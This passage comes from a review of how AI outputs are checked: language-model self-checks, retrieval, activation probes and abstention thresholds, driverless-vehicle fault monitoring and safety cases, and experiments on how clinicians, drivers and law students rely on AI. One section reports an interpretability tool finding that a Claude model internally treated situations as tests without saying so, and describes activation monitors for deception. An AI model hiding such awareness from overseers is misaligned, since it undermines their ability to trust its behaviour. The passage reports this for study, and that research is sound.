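A system can also look for support outside the model. It searches a database for passages that seem relevant, then has a model write an answer from them or judge whether they support an answer it has already written. These passages may contain information the model lacks, but the search can miss the right document, and the model can misread the passages it gets.

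AI systems have often made false or unsupported statements in legal research. Demir cites an evaluation in which commercial tools that use retrieval did so on 17% to 33% of queries, although some were advertised as free of invented material. In another study, the rate for general-purpose models was 58% or more. The two studies used different questions, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much retrieval helped, and both tested products that have since been updated.

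A model given the right document must still detect when that document does not answer the question. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested this with 500 research questions, each paired with the abstract of a medical paper with its conclusions removed. Experts had labelled 55 of the abstracts inconclusive, so the right answer was "maybe". GPT-6 Sol gave that answer for about a quarter of them and answered yes or no for the rest. A doctor who used it to check a treatment claim against the literature would often see inconclusive evidence reported as a definite finding. The labels are debatable, however, because a single expert agreed with the reference answers only 78.0% of the time, about the same as the model.

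### Signals from inside the model

A model's written confidence may leave out information that its internal activity contains. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B at the line break just after its answer, before any instruction to check the answer. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from this activity whether the model would later approve the answer.

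Given two wrong answers, one that the model would later flag and one that it would approve, the probe distinguished them about 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the best combination of outward signals, including stated confidence. The probe also did slightly better than chance at predicting which revised answers would be right, which outward signals could not predict at all. To test whether this activity plays a part in detecting errors, Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the model's internal record of the answer, which almost eliminated its ability to spot mistakes. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone brought back about 74% of that ability.

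This is good evidence that models evaluate their answers internally, and it might let a developer trigger a revision only when one is likely to succeed. But the probe learned to predict the model's verdict, and the model passes 68% of wrong answers. A hospital needs to know whether an answer is wrong even when the model finds no fault with it. The probe also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell models over the internet do not normally give customers.

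Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also reads internal activity to detect misconduct that a model does not mention in its output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one tool for this, which consists of two language models. The first turns a snapshot of activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, on the theory that this requires descriptions to contain real information, but it does not directly reward descriptions for being true. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool found cases in which the model's activity indicated that it interpreted a situation as a test, although its output did not mention this.

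Such tools are increasingly needed because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human or a program to read. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has therefore turned towards monitors that inspect internal activity. Tools that translate this activity into text already underlie some of the monitors the company runs on its products, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to serve as the main defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day earlier on 2 December 2026, similarly says that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their effectiveness and limits.

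Anthropic's judgement concerns deception and forbidden actions, and it would be a mistake to expect the same tools to do more in a clinic. A monitor might find signs that a model is hiding something, but when a model misreads an X-ray, its activity may not show that the reading is wrong.

### Declining to answer

A model's confidence estimate is useful in practice only if the system acts differently when confidence is low. The usual approach, called abstention, is for the system to answer when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise decline or pass the case to a person.

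How confident a system should be before it answers depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points, and declining scores 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the system should answer only when *p* is above 90%. *I-CALM* (2026) applies this idea in the prompt, by asking the model for its confidence and stating the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The model then chose better which questions to decline, without any retraining.

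The rule requires the model's true chance of being right, and the confidence it states is a poor substitute when it is as overconfident as GPT-6 Sol was on the medical exam. Researchers therefore often set the threshold using cases with known answers. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a common method, which is to try every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 on a separate set of questions and keep the one that leads to the fewest mistakes. This method treats a needless abstention as equal to a wrong answer. Demir points out that the two are very different in law, because a wrong citation can end up in a court filing, while a needless abstention means one more search for a lawyer.

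Demir tested whether AI models decline to answer when no option is correct, using 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to pick the holding (the legal conclusion) for which the court cited it. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered passages. Jev, the most cautious of four models that return only probabilities, did so in 30%, but it also declined to answer 26% of the unaltered passages. None of the text-generating models declined more than 8% of those.

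Most of the text-generating models were cheap versions running at a low reasoning setting, so the results do not show how the best legal tools would perform. Pairing models can help, however. When Demir accepted an answer from the best text-generating model only if a probability model chose the same option, the number of wrong citations halved. More passages then needed human review, which is a sensible trade if a lawyer is available to do it.

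A stronger model was no better at recognising medical questions it could not answer. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho used exam questions that included 162 for which the right choice was "I don't know or cannot answer", some of them about an organ that does not exist. GPT-6 Sol chose that option for 8.6% of the 162 and Jev for 10.5%. Exams normally reward guessing, so a model trained on them may have learned to pick the closest option.

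A model's abstentions are somewhat informative. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) let four reasoning models withdraw their answers on four datasets. In all 16 combinations, they withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones. So a model's refusal to answer is worth taking seriously, as Gemma's flags are, but the fact that it answers is only weak evidence that the question has an answer.

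### Exam questions, patients and court files

All of these experiments depend on knowing the right answer, which affects the questions researchers can ask. Patients don't come with a list of six possible diagnoses, one of which is known to be correct. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho included 34 cases from a Boston hospital that are closer to real practice, but they had to replace the images with their captions and type out the laboratory tables. Someone had also already chosen which facts to include in each case, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to decide which tests to order and which complaints to pursue. A model can be well calibrated on a written summary even when the summary omits the crucial symptom.

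The mix of cases is also artificial, because Demir removed the correct holding from 31% of the passages. At that rate, a model that picks a holding in 38% of such cases would give an unsupported citation in about 12% of all searches for this reason alone. If the right authority were missing in only 5% of a lawyer's searches, the figure would be about 2%. Nobody knows how often real searches lack a correct result, so a lawyer can't use the benchmark to determine which figure is closer.

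Some test sets make models look worse than they would in ordinary use. Humanity's First Exam kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and the set of 915 diagnostic cases excludes those that models solved easily. Other test sets may make models look better, because the questions or the cases behind them appeared in the training data. Demir checked for this by hiding case names and citations, and found that the models knew much of the case law but did not depend on recognising it.

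Many real questions also lack a known correct answer to check against. A biopsy may resolve a diagnosis weeks later, or the patient may recover without anyone learning what was wrong. Two competent lawyers can read the same precedent differently, and most disputes settle before a court decides between them.

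## How automated vehicles monitor themselves, and the safety case

When a language model checks its own answer, it often repeats its original mistake. Many of the checks in a driverless vehicle are easier because they measure physical things, such as brake pressure, the strength of a radar signal or the time since a computer last responded. An engineer can unplug a camera to test whether the vehicle reacts. But the vehicle must also interpret its sensor data, and it does this largely with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

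### From a dirty lens to a safe stop

Aurora, an American company, develops driverless trucks. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), which the company released shortly before its first driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston, explains how the trucks should handle faults:

1. A fault management system runs constant health checks on the sensors, computers and other parts. If a check fails before departure, the system can prevent the truck from driving itself.
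2. Software assesses the range and quality of each sensor's signal. If dirt or rain weakens it, nozzles clean the lens with compressed air and washer fluid in a fraction of a second. If cleaning is not enough, the truck slows down or pulls over.
3. Other software keeps the truck inside its operational design domain, which at launch excluded sustained winds above 25 mph. It rejects routes with unsuitable roads and checks for conditions that the route restrictions do not cover.
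4. When a check fails, the fault management system assesses the rest of the truck and starts a response that engineers chose in advance. After a tyre blowout, for example, the truck pulls over when it can do so safely.
5. The truck ends in what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually stopped out of traffic. If the fault clears before the truck stops, it can drive on. Once it has stopped, a remote employee has to clear it to continue.

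A truck can pull over after a fault only if it can still steer, brake and compute, so Aurora duplicates these functions. Duplicate sensors also let a vehicle compare readings. If two speed sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the vehicle can't tell which. With three, it can usually discard the odd one out. Combining different kinds of sensors helps too, because fog that obscures a camera's view affects radar much less.

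Aurora says a part and its backup are very unlikely to fail together for the same reason. That is plausible for a second set of brakes with its own power supply, but the claim needs more evidence for two computers running the same software, because a programming error would affect both. Knight and Leveson found that even separately written programs can share faults.

Stopping has its own risks. A truck stopped on the shoulder of a busy highway is a hazard, so Aurora's trucks leave the highway if possible and stop on a road beside it. Pulling over can also be the wrong response. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, then dragged the person while pulling over.

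### A simple controller that can take over

Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will always drive safely, but engineers can pair it with a simpler controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design in which a complex controller normally operates the system because it performs better, and a monitor switches control to a simple controller when continuing would be unsafe. The simple controller can do little more than bring the system to safety. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, it does not need to match the complex controller's abilities. It can therefore be small enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.

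Suppose a truck travels at 65 mph, or 29 metres per second. Its brakes reduce its speed by 4 metres per second every second, and they take half a second to act. At speed *v*, with delay *t* and deceleration *a*, it needs this much road to stop:

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 14.5 + 105 ≈ 120 metres

The monitor measures the gap to any stationary object in the lane. If the gap shrinks to nearly 120 metres and the complex controller has not started braking, the simple controller applies the brakes. Engineers can verify this rule without knowing how the neural network plans its route. They still have to choose a safety margin large enough to keep the truck from hitting the object, but not so large that the truck brakes hard for no reason and risks being hit by the car behind.

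Aircraft already use similar designs. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that takes over and performs a set roll and pull-up to prevent an aircraft from flying into the ground. It also describes an alternative that does not require engineers to verify the backup controller in advance. This alternative stores the most recent path it has calculated to be safe and can return to it at any time.

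The design should suit road vehicles well because a truck's backup can usually stop the truck, while an aircraft's backup has to keep it flying. But the design depends on the data the monitor receives. If the perception software misses a stopped car and reports a clear road, the 120-metre rule never triggers the brakes.

### What monitors catch and what they miss

Monitors are good at detecting broken parts, lost signals and exceeded limits, because engineers can specify the normal readings. A camera should send a certain number of images per second, and the wind should stay below 25 mph. These readings can all stay normal when working equipment misreads a scene. For example, an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had detected her seconds before the crash but repeatedly misclassified her.

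Engineers at GE analysed this problem for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026). Their hypothetical system steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after landing. Three cameras each feed a separate unit, in which a neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading. It could be catastrophic if the three units supplied no data or misleading data. Missing data is easy to detect, but a misleading estimate can look like a correct one.

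The design includes two defences. A filter in each unit rejects images unlike those in the training data, and the flight computer must announce a failure if the three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. Both defences could miss an error if glare on a wet runway misled all three networks in the same way, because the images might look ordinary enough to pass the filters and the estimates would agree. Paul and colleagues accept that a network can give a wrong answer to a normal image that was not in its training data, and that such an error is usually impossible to detect without further information. They conclude that a component outside the unit may have to catch these errors.

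A small demonstration network shows why a filter that rejects unfamiliar images is not enough. A version trained only on afternoon images had a squared error about 20 times higher at night, but a filter could have rejected the night images. A second version was trained on images from all conditions, including night, so a filter would have let the night images through. Its error was still four to six times higher at night than in daytime. The images were low-resolution and came from a flight simulator, so the figures do not carry over to real aircraft.

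In a road vehicle, a different kind of sensor can provide some of the missing information. If the camera software detects nothing in the road but lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects something solid, the vehicle can slow down. But no sensor can measure whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, so a wrong prediction about that may trigger no alarm until the pedestrian moves.

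### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators have been cautious about machine learning because it does not fit their usual methods. Engineers of conventional aircraft software can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that they cannot do this with a neural network, because nobody can match its thousands of numerical weights to particular requirements. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes another difficulty. Testers normally check that their cases exercise every part of the code, but a single test case can exercise every part of a neural network.

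Aviation software is graded from A to E by the consequences of its failure, from catastrophic at A to no effect on safety at E. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first exclude machine learning from levels A and B. The first version of a joint international standard, which they expected in mid-2026, covers only levels C and D. The FAA started with a level D program from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore the suggestions.

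The perception software in a driverless car can kill people when it fails, so it would presumably rank near the top of this scale. Road vehicles therefore already use neural networks in a role that aviation regulators are not yet ready to accept. The difference is partly reasonable because a car, unlike an airliner, can stop. But because aviation has no proven method for certifying this kind of software, carmakers can't borrow one. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assessed monitors that take over from AI as one way to limit the risk, and still concluded that aviation needs new standards and certification processes.

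In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that extends to more autonomous operations, in which the human is remote or absent. The FAA is concerned that the planned international standard concentrates on how developers build a model instead of how the finished model performs. It expects companies to provide evidence about the deployed system, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. This is sensible because a careful development process can still produce a network that performs badly at night.

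In a September paper, EASA (2026) suggests that AI tools aviation organisations use in their own work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. The US exemption for medical software that a doctor can review is similar but weaker, because it doesn't require the doctor to carry out the review.

### How a safety case works

Even excellent monitors would not show that a vehicle is safe enough to use. A company argues for the vehicle's safety in a safety case, which *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) breaks down into a claim, the evidence, an argument connecting them, and the context in which the claim should hold. The claim is usually that the vehicle is acceptably safe rather than completely safe, because, as *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points out, some safety incidents are inevitable in open traffic. The context can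 change, and a safety case for one area would not automatically cover new ones. In November 2025, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed the robotaxi company Waymo to expand into more areas, including San Diego and Sacramento.

Engineers often draw the safety argument as a diagram that divides the main claim into smaller ones until each has evidence to support it. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that the most common notation shows how an argument fits together but gives little guidance on whether the evidence is sufficient. A weak test can fit into the diagram as easily as a strong one. Engineers therefore also need to look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail even if all the evidence is accurate.

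A developer might claim in a safety case, for example, that if dirt or rain weakens a truck's lidar, the truck will leave traffic without hitting anything. This claim depends on at least three smaller claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Why it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The truck detects the weakened signal | Engineers coat the lidar with mud in 300 track tests, and the truck detects the problem every time | Road salt may build up more gradually than mud |
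| The other sensors can guide the truck to a stop | Engineers replay 1,000 recorded drives without the lidar data, and the software plans a safe stop each time | Heavy rain may weaken the cameras at the same time |
| The truck can find a place to stop | A survey maps every shoulder on the route | Roadworks may close a shoulder after the survey |

By the rule of three, 300 tests without a miss show only that the truck misses fewer than about 1% of such cases. If the lidar gets this dirty on one trip in 1,000, the truck could miss it as often as once in 100,000 trips. To decide whether that is acceptable, the company also needs to know how often an undetected weak signal leads to a crash.

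The possible reasons for failure matter more than this arithmetic, because the mud tests provide no direct evidence about salt. The engineers could repeat the tests with salt or exclude salted roads from the operational design domain. The second option is cheaper, but the company would also need evidence that it will know which roads are salted.

### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

Several standards help companies search for hazards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed brake sensor. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system can't handle the situation. It sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle can handle them safely. Aurora gives an example of each kind:

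| | Vehicle can handle it | Vehicle can't handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know about it | A broken-down vehicle on the shoulder | Icy roads, which Aurora's trucks avoid |
| Developers have not considered it | A helicopter landing on the highway, which the truck should still detect as an object | A truck carrying wind turbine blades, if the developers had never thought of such loads |

Developers use analysis, simulation and test drives to look for dangerous situations they have not considered. They then improve the vehicle or keep it out of those situations, but they can never show that they have found every such situation. Paul and colleagues likewise acknowledge that it is hard to prove that anyone has identified every way their runway system could fail.

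UL 4600, which the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, covers the safety case for an entire autonomous product. It lists the topics that the case must address, including hazards from machine learning, and calls for independent assessment. It does not set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles, so two companies could both follow it and present evidence of very different strength.

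### Who checks the developer's argument

The usual criticism of safety cases is that developers write their own. People who have spent years on a vehicle, at a company that needs to start earning money from it, are likely to look for evidence that it is safe and to stop when they have enough. A well-known example is the British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed serious dangers.

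Some of Aurora's evidence is open to this criticism. The company simulated fatal truck crashes that happened on its Dallas to Houston route from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, its software could have been driving the truck that started the crash, and Aurora concluded that the software would have prevented all 29. Even if the simulations were accurate, software that fails to prevent one in ten such crashes could still prevent all 29. More importantly, a test based on human drivers' crashes can't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

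Aurora's process for completing its safety case also leaves room for judgement. When the truck passes the test for a requirement, the company marks the related claim as closed. If it fails, a board of senior leaders can have the problem fixed, reduce the risk in some other way, or accept it. A finished safety case can therefore include risks that the company has accepted. At the end of October 2024, Aurora put its "Autonomy Readiness Measure" at 97% closed. This figure measured progress on the safety case, but outsiders could not tell from it how serious the remaining 3% was.

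Independent assessors can reduce the bias, depending on what they examine. Waymo (2025) hired the testing company TÜV SÜD to audit its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed how Waymo writes claims, finds evidence and manages the process, and they interviewed employees to check that the company follows its own policies. They confirmed that the programme met an industry guideline and an international standard for safety cases. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo works methodically, but much weaker evidence that any particular claim about its cars is true, because it covered the process.

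In June 2026 the safety consultancy Edge Case announced that it had spent three months reviewing the structure of Aurora's entire safety case and the evidence for a sample of claims that it selected. It found the case well structured and the claims it checked well supported. However, Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he had no role in selecting projects or influencing the report, but a regulator would still have good reason to want an auditor without such ties.

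Sampling can also miss unsupported claims. Suppose a safety case contains 600 claims, six of them unsupported, and an auditor checks 60 at random. The chance that the sample misses all six is slightly more than half. Auditors can do better by concentrating on the claims whose failure would be most dangerous. If there are only a few of these, it might be worth checking them all.

Measured performance can expose mistakes that both the developer and the auditor missed. Aurora tracks what it calls safety performance indicators, such as how often its trucks brake hard. One hard stop may be the right reaction to a surprise, but a rising rate suggests that something has changed and that engineers should investigate. Indicators are most useful when they test a number in the safety case. In the lidar example, if road records show that dirt weakens the signal on one trip in 200 instead of the claimed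 one in 1,000, the engineers have to re-examine the claim. Aurora accepts in *Guiding the Industry* (2025) that safety cases must change with new data.

But an indicator can miss the same things as the system it measures. If the software calculates the distance to other road users from its own perception, a truck that fails to detect a cyclist will not record a near miss or brake hard. To find such errors, the company needs people or separate software to review raw recordings from a random sample of trips, including trips on which the truck reported nothing unusual. Serious crashes are harder to overlook because they leave damage and often witnesses.

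## How people rely on AI: surveys and experiments

Automated checks can reduce the number of errors that reach a doctor, driver or lawyer, who still has to decide what to do with the output. To study these decisions, researchers survey people about their views of AI and run experiments that record whether people follow it when it is right and when it is wrong.

### What surveys of trust measure

The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a survey of 8,000 members of the UK public and about 2,000 staff of the National Health Service (NHS). In the survey, 54% of the public and 80% of the staff supported using AI for patient care, such as diagnosing illness and recommending treatment. Staff were about twice as likely as the public to agree with specific claims about it.

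| Claim | Public who agree | NHS staff who agree |
|---|---|---|
| AI is safe to use in patient care | 32% | 61% |
| AI will make the right decisions about care | 29% | 58% |
| AI diagnoses illness more accurately than a doctor | 24% | 50% |

We can't tell from these figures which group is closer to the truth. Whether AI diagnoses illness more accurately than a doctor depends on the program, the illness and the doctor, and the question specified none of them. If a company released an update that doubled its program's error rate, the percentages would stay the same until people heard about it. Jacovi and colleagues would call trust like this unwarranted, because it doesn't change when the system does.

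Surveys are better evidence of what people want. When the Health Foundation asked the public to choose between priorities, 72% put strong evidence that AI tools work ahead of getting the tools quickly, and 70% put a human check ahead of faster test results. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* describes workshops with 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff, who reached similar conclusions. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) combines the workshops with polling and finds that support for AI depends on accuracy and human oversight.

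Many people rely on AI without human oversight. King's Health Partners (2026) found that 15% of the UK public had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a family doctor or another NHS service. Of those who sought health advice from AI, 20% said it had not encouraged them to consult a professional.

Opinions about legal AI are similarly hard to interpret. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, had 488 Germans read a story in which a tenant and a landlord each ask an AI tool about their rights, and another AI tool then mediates their dispute in place of a judge. Respondents rated how far the benefits of each tool outweighed its risks on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.29 for the advice and 3.28 for the mediation, although a tool that replaces a judge has much more power over the outcome. The similar ratings could reflect poor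 resolution, in Lee and See's sense, or people may have thought the benefits grew along with the risks.

AI errors were the most common worry for both uses. People who considered AI fair and trustworthy rated its benefits more highly. But how much people said they knew about AI and how often they used it made no clear difference once Kieslich and colleagues accounted for the other factors.

Driverless cars make many people uneasy. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most uneasy, at 73%. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that only 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, and six in ten would be afraid to. Few respondents are likely to have much experience of these cars. Even in Los Angeles County, where robotaxis already operate, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed had recently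 used one, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

People can also be uneasy about self-driving cars for reasons other than safety. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that Britons fear job losses most. According to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most Londoners feel uncomfortable about the cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as cars with human drivers. A person could therefore be uneasy about a car they correctly believe is safe.

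People's stated trust in AI is also an unreliable guide to how much they rely on it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of trust in AI. In the one that deliberately introduced errors, people's trust ratings fell more than their reliance did after the AI made mistakes. In another, telling people that a decision was risky changed their stated trust more than their reliance. A hospital that surveyed its doctors after a month of AI errors could therefore conclude that they had become suitably cautious when they were still accepting wrong outputs.

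### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

To measure reliance, researchers need cases where they know the AI's suggestion is wrong, and the simplest way to get them is to plant the errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues did this in a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each image, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system, then chose their own, using BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists time to get used to the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

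Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar experiment with 20 radiologists in training. Each trainee read 15 invented breast cases, written as text, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with a badly wrong estimate, and each trainee saw only one of them. The trainees then recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a routine screening in a year.

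| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: most experienced | 82% | 46% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early in training | 77% | 45% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: late in training | 91% | 89% |

Inexperienced readers did much worse in both experiments when the suggestions were wrong. The junior residents recommended the right next step in 92% of cancer cases when given a sensible estimate, but in only 48% when given a wrong one.

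It is harder to explain why the senior residents barely faltered when much more experienced radiologists did, but the residents probably had an easier task. Their cases described the findings in words, so they could compare the risk estimate with a written list of warning signs, whereas the radiologists had to find the signs in an image. The wrong estimates were also typically off by about 40 percentage points, and the seniors noticed. Their median confidence was 5 out of 5 for correct estimates and 1 for wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 for the juniors. With only ten residents in each group, it would be risky to conclude that training makes doctors immune to wrong estimates.

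Neither experiment included readers without AI, so the drops in accuracy combine two effects. Right suggestions may have raised accuracy above what the readers could manage alone, while wrong ones lowered it. A randomized study of 457 clinicians, published by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, measured these effects separately. The clinicians diagnosed the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays, and were right 73% of the time on their own. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites the study in arguing that hospitals should test how clinicians respond to incorrect advice.

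A wrong suggestion can therefore do more harm than a typical suggestion does good. If one suggestion in five came from the biased model and the rest from the ordinary one, the losses would roughly cancel the gains (0.2 × 11.3 ≈ 0.8 × 2.9). A hospital can't tell whether its tool does more good than harm without knowing how often the tool is wrong about the hospital's patients.

Good advice can help much more in other tasks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made a right decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support made accuracy worse than with no AI. The factor of ten presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't increase tenfold. With ten times the odds, someone who would be right half the time alone would be right 91% of the time.

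### Physicians working with language models

Language models present a different problem because a doctor can ask them anything, and may word the question poorly or ignore the answer. In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, no clear difference. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the model alone scored 92%.

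The physicians therefore gained almost nothing from a tool that outperformed them. Some of the gap may come from the prompts, which the researchers wrote when they tested the model alone, while the physicians wrote their own. The rest looks like under-reliance, which would not show up in a study that only planted errors. Later trials have been more favourable. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues of 92 physicians making treatment decisions instead of diagnoses, those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it but spent about two minutes longer on each case.

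*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used a setting closer to an actual appointment. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with language models playing patients based on 40 difficult cases. In a random selection of the consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The doctor could submit up to three diagnoses at the end.

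Doctors using the assistant had the correct diagnosis among their three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The gain could plausibly be from 3 to 23 percentage points. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant. The doctors' first choice was also right more often with it, but that difference could have been chance. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. The doctors without it were not allowed to look anything up, which makes the assistant look better than it would if they had been able to use ordinary reference sources.

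To measure over-reliance, the researchers also ran the assistant in the other consultations, with its suggestions hidden. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not, because a misleading case can fool both doctors and AI. Had the researchers looked only at the assisted consultations, they might have blamed the assistant for all of these errors. Only the difference of about 17 percentage points can be attributed to it, and that difference was not statistically significant.

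In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate mistakes. They scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the other half. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

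### Drivers who supervise and drivers who take over

A driver who supervises a car's automation has seconds to notice an error, whereas a doctor may have minutes or days. In a test-track study published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people spend about half an hour supervising a car that steered and braked almost perfectly. The researchers had told them about the system's limits and their responsibility to intervene, and the car reminded them if they stopped watching the road. Then the car failed to react to an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary vehicle or a large bag. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit it, although they were looking straight at it.

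The reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but many of those who crashed had apparently come to expect the car to deal with whatever was ahead. This is a problem for rules that require cars to detect inattentive drivers, as UN Regulation 171 does for driver assistance, because a camera that checks where drivers are looking can't detect whether they expect to have to brake.

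Safety in a level 3 car depends on how quickly the driver can take over. A 2019 analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels nearly 100 metres. An average is a poor basis for a safety rule because the slowest drivers are in the most danger. When Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over without any urgency, the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

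UN Regulation 157 requires a car to wait at least ten seconds after a takeover request before it begins to stop on its own. That is long enough for most drivers in these experiments to take the wheel, and the automatic stop protects those who take longer. But a driver who takes the wheel in time can still steer badly at first. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed back control.

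### Law students with AI tools

Experiments in law have mostly measured speed and quality. In a study released in 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 60 law students realistic legal tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without. The model made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. In 2025, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, by Schwarcz and colleagues, compared two newer tools using 127 law students and six tasks. The tools were OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent AI, which retrieved legal sources before answering. Both made the students more productive on most tasks and improved the quality of some of their work.

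Students who used o1-preview also submitted more invented material than students without AI, so they had failed to catch some of the model's false output. Students who used Vincent AI submitted about as much as those without AI, which suggests that retrieval helped. Law students may check less carefully than a lawyer who has to sign a court filing.

These experiments do not show whether reviewers notice what an AI tool leaves out, because neither included deliberate omissions. Researchers could give lawyers a draft that cites only real cases but lacks a controlling precedent, and count how many notice that it is missing. They would also need a comparison group that researched the question without AI, because lawyers miss precedents on their own too.

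Sánchez reports that people were much less accurate at reading medical images when an AI missed a cancer. A lawyer may find it even harder than a radiologist to notice what an AI has missed, because the radiologist can at least see the whole image.

### Confidence scores

One proposed remedy is to tell users how confident the AI is, so that they know which answers to check. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this with 184 adults and 20 hard logic puzzles in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper for a 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Participants first answered each puzzle alone. They then saw a supposed AI system's answer, given with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers had scripted the system to be right on exactly half of the puzzles.

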